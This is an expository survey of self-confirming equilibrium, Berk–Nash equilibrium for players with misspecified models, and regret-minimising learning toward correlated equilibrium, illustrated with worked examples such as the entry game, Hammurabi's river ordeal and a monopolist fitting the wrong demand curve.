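Fudenberg and Levine (1993) introduced the term "self-confirming equilibrium." In such an equilibrium, each player best responds to a belief about the others that is correct along the path of play but may be wrong elsewhere, so players who repeat the equilibrium never see anything that contradicts their beliefs. Pierpaolo Battigalli had independently reached the idea in 1987 and called it conjectural equilibrium, according to *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Formenti, 2026).

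### Definition and feedback

Suppose that strangers from large populations meet at random to play a game with an order of moves, and that each sees the whole course of their own match but nothing of other matches. Let σ be a profile of strategies, with σᵢ the strategy of player i and σ₋ᵢ the strategies of the others. The profile is a self-confirming equilibrium if, for every player i and every pure strategy s that σᵢ uses with positive probability, there is a belief μ such that

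(a) s maximises player i's expected payoff given μ, and

(b) μ is correct about the opponents' actions at every information set that play reaches with positive probability when player i uses s and the others use σ₋ᵢ.

Nash equilibrium requires μ to be correct at every information set, whether or not play reaches it. Every Nash equilibrium is therefore self-confirming. Every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, so it also has a self-confirming one. If all players move at once and see one another's actions afterward, play reaches every information set and the two concepts coincide.

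Players often see less than the whole course of play. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium and Model Uncertainty* (Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, 2015) allows for this with a feedback function Fᵢ, which gives the message that player i receives for each profile of strategies. The message may be the full course of play, everyone's payoffs, or only player i's own payoff. A player who used s and received m knows only that the opponents used some profile s₋ᵢ for which Fᵢ(s, s₋ᵢ) = m. Condition (b) then requires only that μ predict the true frequency of every message that player i receives when using s.

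Suppose two people bid for a painting in whole numbers, with a coin toss to break ties. It is worth 100 to one bidder, who bids 60, and 40 to the other, who bids 40. If the auctioneer announces only the winner and the price, the winner may believe that the rival bid 59. Bidding 60 is the best response to that belief, and the announcement never contradicts it. The loser does not want to pay more than 60, so the two bids are a self-confirming equilibrium. If the auctioneer announces both bids, the winner finds out that 41 would have been enough, and the bids are no longer a self-confirming equilibrium.

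Finer feedback can never add equilibria. If new messages distinguish everything that the old ones did, a belief that predicts the new messages correctly also predicts the old ones correctly. Every equilibrium under the finer feedback is therefore an equilibrium under the coarser feedback. Formenti proves a similar result for players who suspect that all their models of the opponents are wrong. By contrast, Battigalli and colleagues show that aversion to unknown odds enlarges the set of equilibria, because players learn the odds for the strategies they use but not for the others.

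### A three-player example

Drew Fudenberg and David Kreps devised a game in which false beliefs support an outcome that no Nash equilibrium produces. Player 1 moves first and can continue or stop. If player 1 continues, player 2 has the same choice. If either stops, player 3 chooses which of the two to favour, without knowing who stopped.

| What happens | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
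| Both continue | 1 | 1 |
| Someone stops and player 3 favours player 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Someone stops and player 3 favours player 2 | 0 | 3 |

Suppose player 1 is sure that player 3 would favour player 2, and player 2 is sure that player 3 would favour player 1. Each expects 0 from stopping and 1 from continuing, so both continue. Player 3 never moves, and players 1 and 2 never learn what player 3 would have done.

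In a Nash equilibrium, players 1 and 2 would both need correct beliefs about player 3, so their beliefs would have to match. Let r be the probability that player 3 favours player 1. Player 1 expects 3r from stopping, so continuing is optimal only if r is at most 1/3. Player 2 expects 3(1 − r) from stopping, so continuing is optimal only if r is at least 2/3. No value of r satisfies both conditions.

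At least one of the two would therefore gain by stopping, whatever player 3 would actually do. If player 3 would toss a fair coin, a stop by either player would give each of them 1.5 on average instead of 1, so their false beliefs leave each with a third less than they could have had.

The example depends on player 3 not knowing who stopped. If player 3 knew, always favouring the player who did not stop would make both fears correct, and both players would continue in a Nash equilibrium. Player 3 might not want to carry out this strategy, but Nash equilibrium allows empty threats.

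### When a self-confirming outcome is not a Nash outcome

In the example, two players hold inconsistent beliefs about a third, which is one of the four ways that Fudenberg and Levine (2009) list in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*.

People in the same position can also hold different beliefs. In the entry game, suppose that every incumbent is soft and accommodates. Half the newcomers expect this, enter and get 1. The other half expect a price war, stay out and get 0. Neither group sees anything that contradicts its beliefs. This split cannot occur in a Nash equilibrium, where newcomers would enter half the time only if entering and staying out gave the same payoff. Incumbents would then have to fight half the entrants, but a soft incumbent does better by accommodating.

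Beliefs about several opponents can also be correlated. Suppose player 1 can stay out and get 1.2, or make one of three bets on coins laid down by players 2 and 3. A bet that the coins differ pays 4, a bet on two heads pays 2 and a bet on two tails pays 2. Player 1 believes that players 2 and 3 follow a local custom of showing the same face, and thinks heads and tails are equally likely. The bets then seem to be worth 0, 1 and 1, so player 1 stays out and never learns more. If players 2 and 3 choose independently, staying out is a mistake however likely each is to show heads. If two heads or two tails has a probability above 0.6, the bet on that result is worth more than 1.2. Otherwise, the coins differ more than a third of the time, so the bet that they differ is worth more than 1.33.

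Finally, players can be wrong about chance. A farmer who wrongly believes that a new crop would fail in the local climate never plants it and never finds out. An opponent could adopt the strategy that a player fears, but the climate is a fixed part of the game, so no Nash equilibrium reproduces the farmer's choice.

Self-confirming and Nash equilibrium have the same outcomes when none of these four things can happen. Fudenberg and Levine's review of learning in games gives the conditions for games in which players know the odds of any chance moves. Each player must have one belief that justifies every strategy they use, this belief must treat the opponents as independent, and the game must have "observed deviators", meaning that players can always tell who left the expected path. Yuichiro Kamada later found and repaired an error in the original argument, but the result for games with observed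 deviators still holds.

The condition on deviators always holds in two-player games where the players see the path of play and know the odds of chance moves. So if all newcomers stay out because they wrongly expect a price war, the outcome is the same as in the Nash equilibrium that rests on an empty threat. The self-confirming version is arguably more convincing, since it requires only that newcomers have never tested that belief.

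### Experimentation and patience

A player who suspects that a belief may be false can experiment, which means choosing an action that is not a best response to current beliefs in order to learn from it. Whether false beliefs survive therefore depends on how much players experiment. *Steady State Learning and Nash Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) derives the amount of experimentation from the players' own interests.

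In their model, each position in the game has a large population whose members live for T periods. Every period, the oldest members leave and an equal number of inexperienced ones arrive. Players are matched at random, see the moves in their own matches, and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Their priors don't rule out any opponent strategy. Because they rarely meet the same opponent again, they don't try to influence what others will do later, but they consider how experimenting now could improve their own later choices.

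In a steady state, the share of each population using each strategy stays constant, even as individuals learn and newcomers replace them. Players assume that the frequencies of their opponents' strategies are fixed, which is true in a steady state. A steady state always exists, which can be proved with the same kind of fixed-point argument that Nash used.

For a fixed discount factor δ, the steady states approach self-confirming equilibria as players' lifetime T grows. If players then become more patient, with δ approaching 1, the steady states approach Nash equilibria.

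The entry game shows why patience matters. Suppose that a newcomer gives probability 0.9 to all incumbents fighting and 0.1 to all of them accommodating. One entry would reveal which is true. Entering has an expected payoff of −0.8 in the current round, but with probability 0.1 the newcomer learns that it can get a payoff of 1 in every later round. For a newcomer with a long life, entering is worthwhile if 0.1 × δ/(1 − δ) > 0.8, or δ > 8/9. At δ = 0.8 the newcomer stays out forever, even if every incumbent would accommodate. At δ = 0.95 it enters at once.

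Patient players in the three-player game would also occasionally try stopping. They would learn how often player 3 favours each of them, and the outcome in which both continue would not last. This result supports Nash equilibrium as a prediction for patient players whose opportunities recur often, but it describes only the steady states and does not show that a population that starts elsewhere will reach one.

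### What players can deduce from payoffs

Players in a self-confirming equilibrium learn from experience. A newcomer who knows an incumbent's payoffs could also work out, without ever entering, that a soft incumbent would accommodate, but the definition leaves out this kind of reasoning about opponents' motives.

A self-confirming equilibrium need not be rationalizable. A strategy is rationalizable if it is a best response to a belief under which the opponents also best respond to beliefs of the same kind, and so on. Suppose that a diner chooses between a familiar café, worth 0, and a new restaurant, worth 2 if the food is good and −1 if it is bad. The restaurant decides how to cook before it knows who is coming, and good cooking always earns it more. The diner expects bad food, goes to the café and learns nothing about the restaurant. This is self-confirming if the diner observes only their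 own payoff. But the restaurant would never choose to cook badly, so a rationalizable strategy cannot rest on the diner's belief, and going to the café is not rationalizable.

Even when players see the whole path of play, self-confirming equilibrium allows a player to believe that an opponent would act against its own interests if it had to move. Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine (1999) exclude such beliefs by defining rationalizable self-confirming equilibrium in *Payoff Information and Self-Confirming Equilibrium*. They describe each player by a set of possible versions, each of which combines a strategy with a belief. Every version must predict the actual path of play, and its strategy must be optimal at every information set that the strategy itself does not rule out, including those that play never reaches. Each player may expect the others to play only strategies that belong to one of their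 versions.

In the entry game, a soft incumbent cannot prevent the newcomer from entering, so every version of it must accommodate an entrant. A newcomer that knows the incumbent is soft deduces this and enters. In two-stage games where the second mover sees the first move, the concept generally gives the same answer as backward induction, which solves a game from its last move to its first.

Whether the three-player outcome survives depends on player 3's payoffs. Suppose player 3 gets 0 from favouring player 1, and favouring player 2 gives player 3 x if player 1 stopped and y if player 2 stopped. If x and y are both positive, player 3 favours player 2 either way. Player 2 can work this out and stops. If both are negative, player 1 stops for the same reason. But if one is positive and the other negative, player 3's choice depends on a guess about who stopped. Players 1 and 2 can still disagree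 about what player 3 will guess, so both may continue even though they know all the payoffs.

Dekel and colleagues do not require a strategy to be optimal at points that the strategy rules out. A player who reaches such a point has done something unexpected, and the others may reasonably conclude that they were wrong about that player's payoffs. Dekel and colleagues prove that their concept is robust to small, independent doubts about payoffs and that a stricter one, which requires optimality at those points too, is not.

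### Hammurabi's river

Patient players test their own deviations, but they may test much less at points that play reaches only after someone else has deviated. Suppose that everyone experiments with probability 1/t in round t. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so players on the path of play experiment infinitely often. A player who moves only after another player's experiment experiments in round t with probability 1/t², which gives an expected total of only about 1.6 experiments over all rounds.

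Fudenberg and Levine (2006) apply this idea to the Code of Hammurabi in *Superstition and Rational Learning*. Under the code's second law, an accused man had to leap into the river. If he sank, his accuser took his house. If he escaped unhurt, the accuser was put to death and the accused took the accuser's house. The law depends on a superstition that the guilty are more likely to drown than the innocent. Fudenberg and Levine ask why the Babylonians needed such an elaborate procedure when they could have taught that lightning strikes criminals dead.

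In the model, a suspect decides whether to commit a crime. If the suspect does, a witness either accuses the suspect truthfully or falsely accuses someone else. Suppose anyone thrown into the river drowns with probability 1/2, punishment lowers a player's payoff by 10, and the crime and the false accusation are each worth 2 to the person who commits them.

| Choice of the witness | Payoff the witness expects | True average payoff |
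|---|---|---|
| Accuse the criminal | −5 | −5 |
| Accuse an innocent person | 2 − 10 = −8 | 2 − 5 = −3 |

The witness believes that the innocent always survive, so a false accusation seems to bring certain punishment. The witness therefore tells the truth, and a potential criminal who expects this gets 2 − 5 = −3 from crime and 0 from staying honest. In equilibrium nobody commits crimes, though young people may try crime and learn that it leaves them worse off. Because crimes are rare, few people are ever witnesses, and those who are don't expect to be witnesses again soon, so they would have little chance to use anything they learned by experimenting with a lie.

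The lightning superstition fails because potential criminals can test it directly and often. Patient young people would commit a few crimes, discover that lightning strikes them no more than anyone else, and keep committing crimes. A third possibility is to drop the river and punish the suspect on the witness's word. Witnesses would then know they could lie safely, so the threat of truthful testimony would not deter anyone.

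Fudenberg and Levine define a subgame-confirmed equilibrium as a Nash equilibrium in which play is also self-confirming in every part of the game that begins one step off the path. Players can still hold false beliefs about play two or more steps off the path. For example, suppose three players move in turn and each can end the game or pass. A player who ends it gets 1 and the others get 0, but if all three pass, each gets 2. Player 3 would pass. Player 2 wrongly expects player 3 to end the game, and so would end it. Player 1 correctly predicts player 2's choice and ends the game at once. All three would do better if everyone passed, but player 2 hardly ever gets a turn and has little reason to test the belief about player 3.

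Fudenberg and Levine prove that patient learners can sustain such equilibria in games where every player sees all earlier moves and moves at most once, with some further conditions on ties and randomisation. The result requires off-path opportunities to be rare. If some crimes would happen regardless of incentives, sufficiently patient witnesses would find it worthwhile to try making false accusations, and the superstition would collapse. They also treat a criminal or accuser as something like a family or gang, because people who die in the river learn nothing from it.

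### Untested economic policies

Governments often have to judge policies they have never tried. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that a statistical relation estimated under one policy may break down under another, an argument known as the Lucas critique. In their paper on the critique, Fudenberg and Levine use a game between a dictator and a peasant to connect it to self-confirming equilibrium.

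The peasant can eat seed corn, which is worth 1, or plant it and grow 4 units. The dictator takes 1 unit under a low tax and all 4 under a high tax. The dictator has promised to charge the high tax only in wartime, which happens half the time. Planting is then worth 1.5 on average, so the peasant plants, and the dictator collects an average of 2.5. An econometrician who studies the records finds that low taxes raise 1 and high taxes raise 4, and recommends permanent high taxes. The peasant then eats the seed corn and revenue falls to zero.

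This error corrects itself because acting on it produces evidence against it, but an error that discourages a good policy does not correct itself. In a simplified model of inflation, the policymaker gets a payoff of 2 if unemployment is low and 1 more if inflation is low. Unemployment would be low under either policy, so low inflation would give the policymaker 3. But a policymaker who believes that low inflation causes high unemployment expects only 1 from it, and so keeps inflation high, gets 2 and never sees evidence of the mistake. Thomas Sargent, Noah Williams and Tao Zha, whose research inspired the example, doubt that such an equilibrium can explain either the rising inflation of the 1970s or its fall in the 1980s. They prefer a model in which the government's mistaken beliefs change as data accumulate.

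Fudenberg and Levine also simulated a policymaker who can keep a policy worth 0 or try a new one that yields 1 or −1 in each period. They measured the share of time, with later periods discounted, that the policymaker spends on the better policy. When the policymaker expected −0.5 from a new policy worth 0.5 on average, the share was 0, even with a discount factor of 0.9. When the policymaker expected 0.5 from a policy worth −0.5, the share was 0.475. Patience can make a pessimistic policymaker do better than an optimistic one. With the same discount factor, a policymaker who expected −0.2 from a policy worth 0.9 tried it, and the share was 0.965.

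Small experiments can also mislead. Suppose two countries both grant monopolies to attract a foreign investor, which produces a total benefit of 3 in each. If one stops, the investor moves everything to the other, so the country that stopped gets 0 and the other gets 6. An international agency that studies such episodes would conclude that monopolies are essential. But if both stopped at once, the investor would stay in both and the benefit would be 4 in each.

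### Does the concept allow too much?

If players can believe anything about what they never see, a theorist can justify too many outcomes. In Frank Hahn's earlier work on conjectural equilibria, firms know their current profits but wrongly expect any change in price to reduce them, so almost any price level can persist. Fudenberg and Levine accept that this is a poor application of the idea. Firms constantly change their prices slightly, and inflation changes their real prices even when they do nothing, so they get plenty of evidence about nearby prices. Self-confirming equilibrium is a more plausible explanation when tests are expensive, slow or hard to interpret, as with a change in tax policy.

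Self-confirming equilibrium still excludes some outcomes that other theories of mistaken belief allow. In their review, Fudenberg and Levine give the example of purely speculative trade, in which people trade only because they disagree about what an asset will be worth. One trader's gain is another's loss, so they can't all be right to expect a profit, and those who lose will notice it in their own accounts. Such trade therefore cannot continue in a self-confirming equilibrium, even though every trader may have false beliefs about trades that nobody makes.

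## Players whose models are wrong: Berk–Nash equilibrium

A self-confirming equilibrium requires beliefs that agree with everything a player observes, but some players' models allow no such beliefs. People often explain what they see with a simple model, such as a straight-line demand curve or a constant tax rate. If the truth lies outside the model, statisticians call the model misspecified, and there may be no version of it that fits the data. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, define an equilibrium for players who learn within a misspecified model and end up with the version that fits best.

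### Best-fitting beliefs

A subjective model is a set Θ of theories that a player considers possible. Each theory θ gives a probability Q_θ(y | x) to every consequence y of each action x. The true probabilities, Q(y | x), depend on the environment and on the opponents' strategies. If the player uses action x with probability σ(x), the misfit of a theory is

K(σ, θ) = Σₓ σ(x) Σ_y Q(y | x) · ln[Q(y | x) / Q_θ(y | x)].

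The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero if the theory is exactly right about action x and positive otherwise. Because the divergence for each action x is weighted by σ(x), errors about actions the player never uses do not count.

A strategy profile is a Berk–Nash equilibrium if each player has a belief μ over Θ such that

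(a) every action the player uses maximises expected payoff given μ, and

(b) μ gives positive probability only to theories with the smallest misfit K(σ, θ).

This measure of fit follows from Bayes' rule. Each observation multiplies the odds between two theories by the ratio of its probabilities under them. Over many rounds, the log odds in favor of the better-fitting theory grow at a rate proportional to the difference between the two misfits, so the worse theory's probability shrinks exponentially. The statistician Robert Berk proved in 1966 that a Bayesian's beliefs concentrate on the best-fitting theories even when all of them are false.

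Esponda and Pouzo (2026), in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, illustrate Berk's theorem with a fair coin. An observer who thinks the probability of heads must be one of 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9 becomes certain that it is 0.6. After 100 tosses, the odds of 0.6 against 0.3 have typically grown by a factor of about 800. If the observer allows only 0.25 and 0.75, the two fit equally well, and the logarithm of the odds is a random walk with no drift, so the observer's confidence swings between the two values forever.

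Nash and self-confirming equilibrium are special cases of Berk–Nash equilibrium. If Θ contains a theory that matches the true probabilities, the smallest possible misfit is zero. Every theory the player still believes is then exactly right about the actions the player uses, so the equilibrium is self-confirming. If the best-fitting theories also agree about the unused actions, they must all be right about those too, because the true theory is one of them, and the equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium.

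Every finite game has a Berk–Nash equilibrium under a mild condition. If a theory in Θ gives zero probability to a possible event, there must be theories arbitrarily close to it in Θ that give the event positive probability. Without this condition, an equilibrium may not exist. Suppose action A succeeds a quarter of the time and action B three quarters of the time, but the player considers only two theories. In the first, A never succeeds and B succeeds three quarters of the time. In the second, each succeeds a quarter of the time. If the payoffs make A better under the first theory and B better under the second, no strategy is an equilibrium. If the player ever uses A, its successes rule out the first theory, so B is better. If the player uses only B, the first theory fits perfectly, so A is better.

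### A monopolist with the wrong demand curve

Esponda and Pouzo's main example is a monopolist with no costs who can charge 2 or 10. Sales average 34 at the low price and 2 at the high price, with a random shock that has a standard deviation of 1. Average revenue is therefore 68 at the low price and 20 at the high price, so the monopolist should always charge 2.

The monopolist does not know this and believes that average sales at price x are a − bx, with a between 33 and 40 and b between 3 and 3.5. The line through the true points has a = 42 and b = 4, both outside those ranges.

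| Prices charged | Best-fitting line | Predicted revenue at 2 | Predicted revenue at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10 | Several, such as 37 − 3.5x | 60 | 20 |
| Always 2 | 40 − 3x | 68 | 100 |
| 2 in 35 rounds of 36, otherwise 10 | 40 − 3.33x | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| (True demand) | 42 − 4x | 68 | 20 |

If the monopolist always charges 10, every line that fits its sales implies that 2 would earn more. If it always charges 2, only 40 − 3x fits. That line correctly predicts sales at a price of 2, but at a price of 10 it predicts sales of 10 units when the true figure is 2, so charging 10 looks more profitable. Always charging the same price therefore can't be an equilibrium.

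In the only equilibrium, the monopolist charges 2 with probability 35/36 and 10 with probability 1/36. The few sales figures from the high price raise the estimated slope to 10/3, where the two prices seem to earn the same. The monopolist wrongly expects sales of 33.3 at the low price and 6.7 at the high price. Its prediction of average revenue is still exactly right, because the best-fitting slope always matches average revenue when the intercept is at its limit.

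### Harmless and costly errors

A wrong model need not lead to wrong choices. In another of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, a worker facing a progressive tax works too hard if they mistake the average tax rate for the marginal rate. But if shocks to income follow a normal distribution, a worker who fits a straight line with an intercept to their taxes and income works the right amount, because the line's slope equals the average marginal rate over the incomes they might earn.

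Other errors last because the player's own choices generate the evidence for them. An instructor praises or criticises students after a first performance and then sees a second. The two performances are independent, but the instructor thinks the second equals the first plus an effect of the feedback. Students criticised after a poor performance usually improve and students praised after a good one usually get worse, so criticism seems to help and praise seems to harm. Suppose performances have a standard deviation of 1 and undeserved feedback lowers the instructor's payoff by twice the distance of the performance from the average. In equilibrium the instructor criticises about 81% of students. Criticism appears to raise the next performance by 0.33, and praise appears to lower it by 1.43.

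A buyer may also overlook that sellers ask more for better goods. Suppose half the goods are bad, with an asking price of 2 and a value of 1 to the buyer, and half are good, with an asking price of 6 and a value of 9. The buyer trades and pays its bid if the bid is at least the asking price, and it sees every price and value afterwards. It learns that the average value is 5 and thinks value is unrelated to price, so a bid of 2 seems worth ½ × (5 − 2) = 1.5. In fact, a bid of 2 buys only bad goods and loses 0.5 a round on average.

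This buyer would do better with less information. If it saw the value only of goods it bought, it would learn that they are worth 1 and stop bidding. For players with correct models, finer feedback can only remove self-confirming equilibria, but here it creates an equilibrium in which the buyer loses money.

### Whether learning settles

Esponda and Pouzo justify Berk–Nash equilibrium with a model of players who repeat the game, update by Bayes' rule and maximise the current round's payoff. Small random shocks to payoffs make behaviour change smoothly with beliefs. If the players' strategies converge with positive probability, the limit is a Berk–Nash equilibrium of the game with the shocks. The players assume that their environment is stationary, which is true only in the limit because the others are also learning.

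The theorem does not imply that strategies converge. Esponda and Pouzo prove a partial converse: players can reach any given equilibrium if they start from suitable priors and make mistakes that fade with time, provided that the best-fitting theories make the same predictions about the actions in use. This requires the strong assumption that players keep making mistakes in favour of one particular equilibrium, so the result gives little guidance about which equilibrium to expect.

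Without payoff shocks, the monopolist never settles on a price but keeps switching between 2 and 10. Yaw Nyarko found such a cycle in a similar problem in 1991. In *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019) analyse such cycles by tracking the share of rounds in which the player has used each action. In the long run, beliefs depend only on these shares. If the monopolist has charged 10 in fewer than one round in 36, the best-fitting line makes 10 look better, so it charges 10 and the share rises. If the share is above 1/36, it charges 2 and the share falls. The share therefore approaches 1/36, and the mixed equilibrium describes the monopolist's behaviour over time even though the monopolist never randomises. In some of their other examples, even the shares do not converge.

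Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2021), in *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning*, show that a single player's choice can settle on an action for good only if that action is optimal under every belief over the best-fitting theories. Berk–Nash equilibrium requires only that it be optimal under one such belief. Suppose the observer who thinks the coin's probability of heads is 0.25 or 0.75 can bet on heads or tails, winning or losing 1, or abstain and get 0.1. Abstaining is the right choice because the coin is fair, and it is a Berk–Nash equilibrium because it is optimal for someone who thinks the two values equally likely. But the observer's confidence keeps swinging between the two values, leading to long stretches of betting on heads and then on tails, and the observer never settles on abstaining.

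Suppose an action is the only best choice under every best-fitting theory. Then for any probability below one, there is a range of initial beliefs from which play converges to that action with at least that probability, however patient the player is. If the player thinks that their actions do not affect outcomes, play converges to it with positive probability from any initial belief. Mira Frick, Ryota Iijima and Yuhta Ishii study beliefs directly, without modelling actions. According to Fudenberg and colleagues, they give conditions for local and global convergence when the player considers finitely many theories.

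Economists now use stability to choose among equilibria. In *Implicit Incentive Provision with Misspecified Learning* (2025), society's belief about productivity affects behaviour, and the resulting data determine a new best-fitting belief. An equilibrium is a belief that reproduces itself. There may be several, and the paper keeps only those to which beliefs return after a small disturbance. *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I* (2026) extends the definition of Berk–Nash equilibrium beyond myopic players to those who follow a general rule for turning beliefs into actions.

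### Which wrong models survive

All these results take the wrong model as given. He and Libgober (2020), in *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability*, ask whether people with a wrong model could spread through a population of people with a correct one, assuming that the model that leads to higher actual payoffs gains followers.

A wrong model can help a player when others react to it. Suppose two firms each choose a quantity, the market price falls by 1 for each unit sold, and the price would exceed the unit cost by 12 if nothing were sold. Two firms with correct models sell 4 each and earn 16 each. Now suppose a few firms think the price falls by only ½ per unit, and infer the rest of the demand curve from the prices they see. Against a rival with a correct model, such a firm sells 6 in equilibrium. The rival sees this and cuts back to 3. The misinformed firm earns 18, because its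 error works like a commitment to sell a lot.

The advantage depends on rivals recognising which kind of firm they face. It also requires that a player's payoff depend on what others do, since otherwise no wrong model can beat a correct one. When people face several different games, a single fixed error may be useful in some and harmful in others. He and Libgober construct an entrant who thinks that outcomes depend only on its own action and learns from data which outcomes to expect in each game. In their numerical example, people with correct models earn at most 0.3 in one game and 0.4 in the other, while the entrant earns 0.3 and 0.5. No entrant with a single fixed belief about the game can do better than people with correct models in that example.

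Learning also means that players with a wrong model can do worse than others when they are rare and better when they are common. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players get 2 each if both invest little and 2.5 each if both invest a lot. If only one invests a lot, that player gets 0.5 and the other gets 3. Players in group B overestimate how much joint investment raises productivity, and overestimate it more when they observe low investment. When B is rare, its members mostly meet players who invest little, conclude that high investment is worthwhile even against them, and get 0.5. When B is common, its members mostly see high investment and so overestimate less. They then invest a lot with one another and little with outsiders, and earn 2.5 on average while the outsiders earn 2.

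### Players who distrust their own models

The players so far maximise expected payoff, so they treat a bet with unknown odds like one with known odds. Battigalli and colleagues dropped this assumption in 2015 with smooth self-confirming equilibrium, in which players may be averse to unknown odds (ambiguity). Such a player calculates an action's expected payoff under each theory, applies a concave function φ to each one, and averages the results. Concavity lowers the value of actions whose expected payoff varies a lot from one theory to another.

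Suppose a player must choose between a sure 0.4, a bet that opponents show heads and a bet that they show tails, where a winning bet pays 1 and a losing one pays 0. One of the two bets must seem worth at least 0.5 to an ordinary Bayesian, who therefore always bets and learns what the opponents do. Suppose instead that φ is the square root, and the player thinks that the opponents either all show heads or all show tails, with equal probability. Averaging φ of the payoffs gives ½√1 + ½√0 = 0.5 for each bet, the same as for a sure 0.25. The player therefore takes the 0.4, which no Bayesian belief could support, and never learns more if the opponents' actions stay hidden.

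Battigalli's players still trust that one of their theories is true, whereas Formenti models players who suspect that none is. These players evaluate an action by its worst case over all probability distributions, including those outside the model, with a penalty that grows with a distribution's distance from the model.

This can prevent a mixed Nash equilibrium from being self-confirming. Suppose parking legally is worth 0 to a motorist, and parking illegally is worth 1 if no warden comes and −1 if one does. Patrolling costs the warden 1, and catching an offender is worth 2. In the only Nash equilibrium, wardens patrol half the time and half the motorists park illegally. If motorists distrust their models, with the Kullback–Leibler divergence as the penalty, illegal parking is worth −ln[½(e + 1/e)], or about −0.43, even to a motorist who predicts exactly the right frequency of patrols. Every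 motorist would then park legally, so the Nash equilibrium is not self-confirming. Motorists would be indifferent only if wardens patrolled about 27% of the time.

The same example shows why greater aversion to uncertainty need not enlarge the set of equilibria, although it does in Battigalli and colleagues' model. Formenti's players assign lower values even to the actions they use, whose odds they know. He proves that if players instead fear only errors that their feedback could not have revealed, and observe their own payoffs, mixed Nash equilibria are again self-confirming and greater aversion cannot remove equilibria.

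### Would players notice the misfit?

An obvious objection to Berk–Nash equilibrium is that a player whose predictions keep failing should notice and look for a better model. Bayes' rule alone does not lead a player to do this, because it compares the theories in Θ only with one another. If they all fit badly, the best of them still ends up with all the probability. Esponda and Pouzo accept in their 2026 chapter that their players never consider that the model might be wrong. They think this assumption is natural for biases that people do not recognise in themselves, but less so for people who know that their models are approximations.

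The objection is strong in the monopolist's case. Each time it charges 10, it expects to sell 6.7 and sells about 2, an error of nearly five standard deviations. Even if it had given the true demand curve a prior probability of only one in a million, it would need about 27 rounds on average to think that curve as likely as its equilibrium belief. But if sales were noisier, with shocks that had a standard deviation of 10, it would need about 2,700 rounds.

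The buyer should also notice, since it expects to gain 1.5 a round but loses 0.5. The instructor's error is harder to notice, because average performance after praise and after criticism is exactly what the instructor's model predicts. Only comparing individual students' first and second performances would expose the error, and an instructor who believes the model has little reason to do that.

In other cases, players see no sign that their model is wrong. The firm that underestimates how quantity affects price predicts the average price correctly at the quantities it and its rivals sell, and would earn less if it knew the truth. Esponda and Pouzo also describe a government that thinks inflation lowers unemployment, when only unexpected inflation does. As long as the public's forecast stays the same, the government's model fits the data perfectly, and the government chooses the same policy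 it would if it understood the economy.

A player who notices a misfit also needs a better theory to replace the old one. Esponda and colleagues cite evidence that many mistaken beliefs persist with experience, which suggests that people often do not find one. Some economists now model players who test how well their theories fit and change those that fail. For such players, a Berk–Nash equilibrium with a large and regular misfit, like the monopolist's, is a poor prediction of where learning ends.

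## Players who minimise regret and reach correlated equilibrium

The monopolist and the buyer make mistakes because they trust a wrong model. A player can instead do without a model, or any belief about the opponents, and track how well each action would have done. The player then follows a rule that keeps regret small whatever the opponents do, meaning that no simple change to past choices would have earned much more. The statistician James Hannan showed in 1957 that such rules exist. When every player follows one, the record of their play approaches a looser kind of equilibrium than Nash's.

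### External regret and swap regret

Suppose that a player used the actions a₁, …, a_T over T rounds while the opponents used b₁, …, b_T. The player's external regret is

max_a Σₜ [u(a, bₜ) − u(aₜ, bₜ)],

the payoff that the player would have gained by always using the best single action in hindsight. Swap regret is

max_f Σₜ [u(f(aₜ), bₜ) − u(aₜ, bₜ)],

where f replaces each action, wherever the player used it, with another action or with itself. Replacing every action with Heads is one possible f, so swap regret is never smaller than external regret.

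Suppose that in four rounds of matching pennies the Matcher shows Heads, Heads, Tails, Tails and the Mismatcher shows Tails, Tails, Heads, Heads. The Matcher wins no rounds. Always showing Heads would have won two rounds, so the Matcher's external regret is 2. Showing Tails in place of each Heads and Heads in place of each Tails would have won all four, so its swap regret is 4.

A learning rule has vanishing regret if its regret divided by T tends to zero whatever the opponents do. Such a rule has to randomise. If the Matcher's rule is deterministic, a Mismatcher who knows it can win every round, although the Matcher would have won at least half of them by always playing the better of the two faces.

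The best-known rule, Hedge, plays each action with probability proportional to exp(η × the total payoff it would have earned so far), where η is a learning rate. If η is 0.1, an action that is 10 points ahead of another is 2.7 times as likely to be played. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) shows that with k actions, payoffs between 0 and 1 and a suitable learning rate, the expected regret per round over T rounds is at most 2√(ln k / T). For ten actions and 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 0.03.

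### Correlated equilibrium

Robert Aumann introduced the equilibrium concept that matches swap regret in 1974. Suppose two drivers approach a one-lane bridge from opposite ends.

| | Wait | Go |
|---|---|---|
| **Wait** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Go** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

This game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them one driver goes and the other waits. In the third, each driver waits with probability 2/3 and gets 4.67 on average.

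A traffic light can do better by picking one of the three combinations other than (Go, Go) with equal probability and showing each driver only their own instruction. A driver told to go knows the other will wait, so going is worth 7 and waiting is worth 6. A driver told to wait thinks the other is equally likely to wait or go, so waiting is worth 4 and going is worth 3.5. Both therefore obey, and each gets 5 on average. Their total of 10 is higher than in any Nash equilibrium, so no lottery over Nash equilibria could produce it.

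Let ψ(s) be the probability of the action profile s. The distribution ψ is a correlated equilibrium if, for every player i and every pair of actions j and k,

Σ ψ(s) [uᵢ(k, s₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(s)] ≤ 0, summing over the profiles in which player i uses j.

A player told to use j then has no reason to use k instead. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, which Hervé Moulin and Jean-Philippe Vial studied in 1978, the same sum runs over all profiles. The player must decide before hearing the instruction whether to obey it or commit to a fixed action k.

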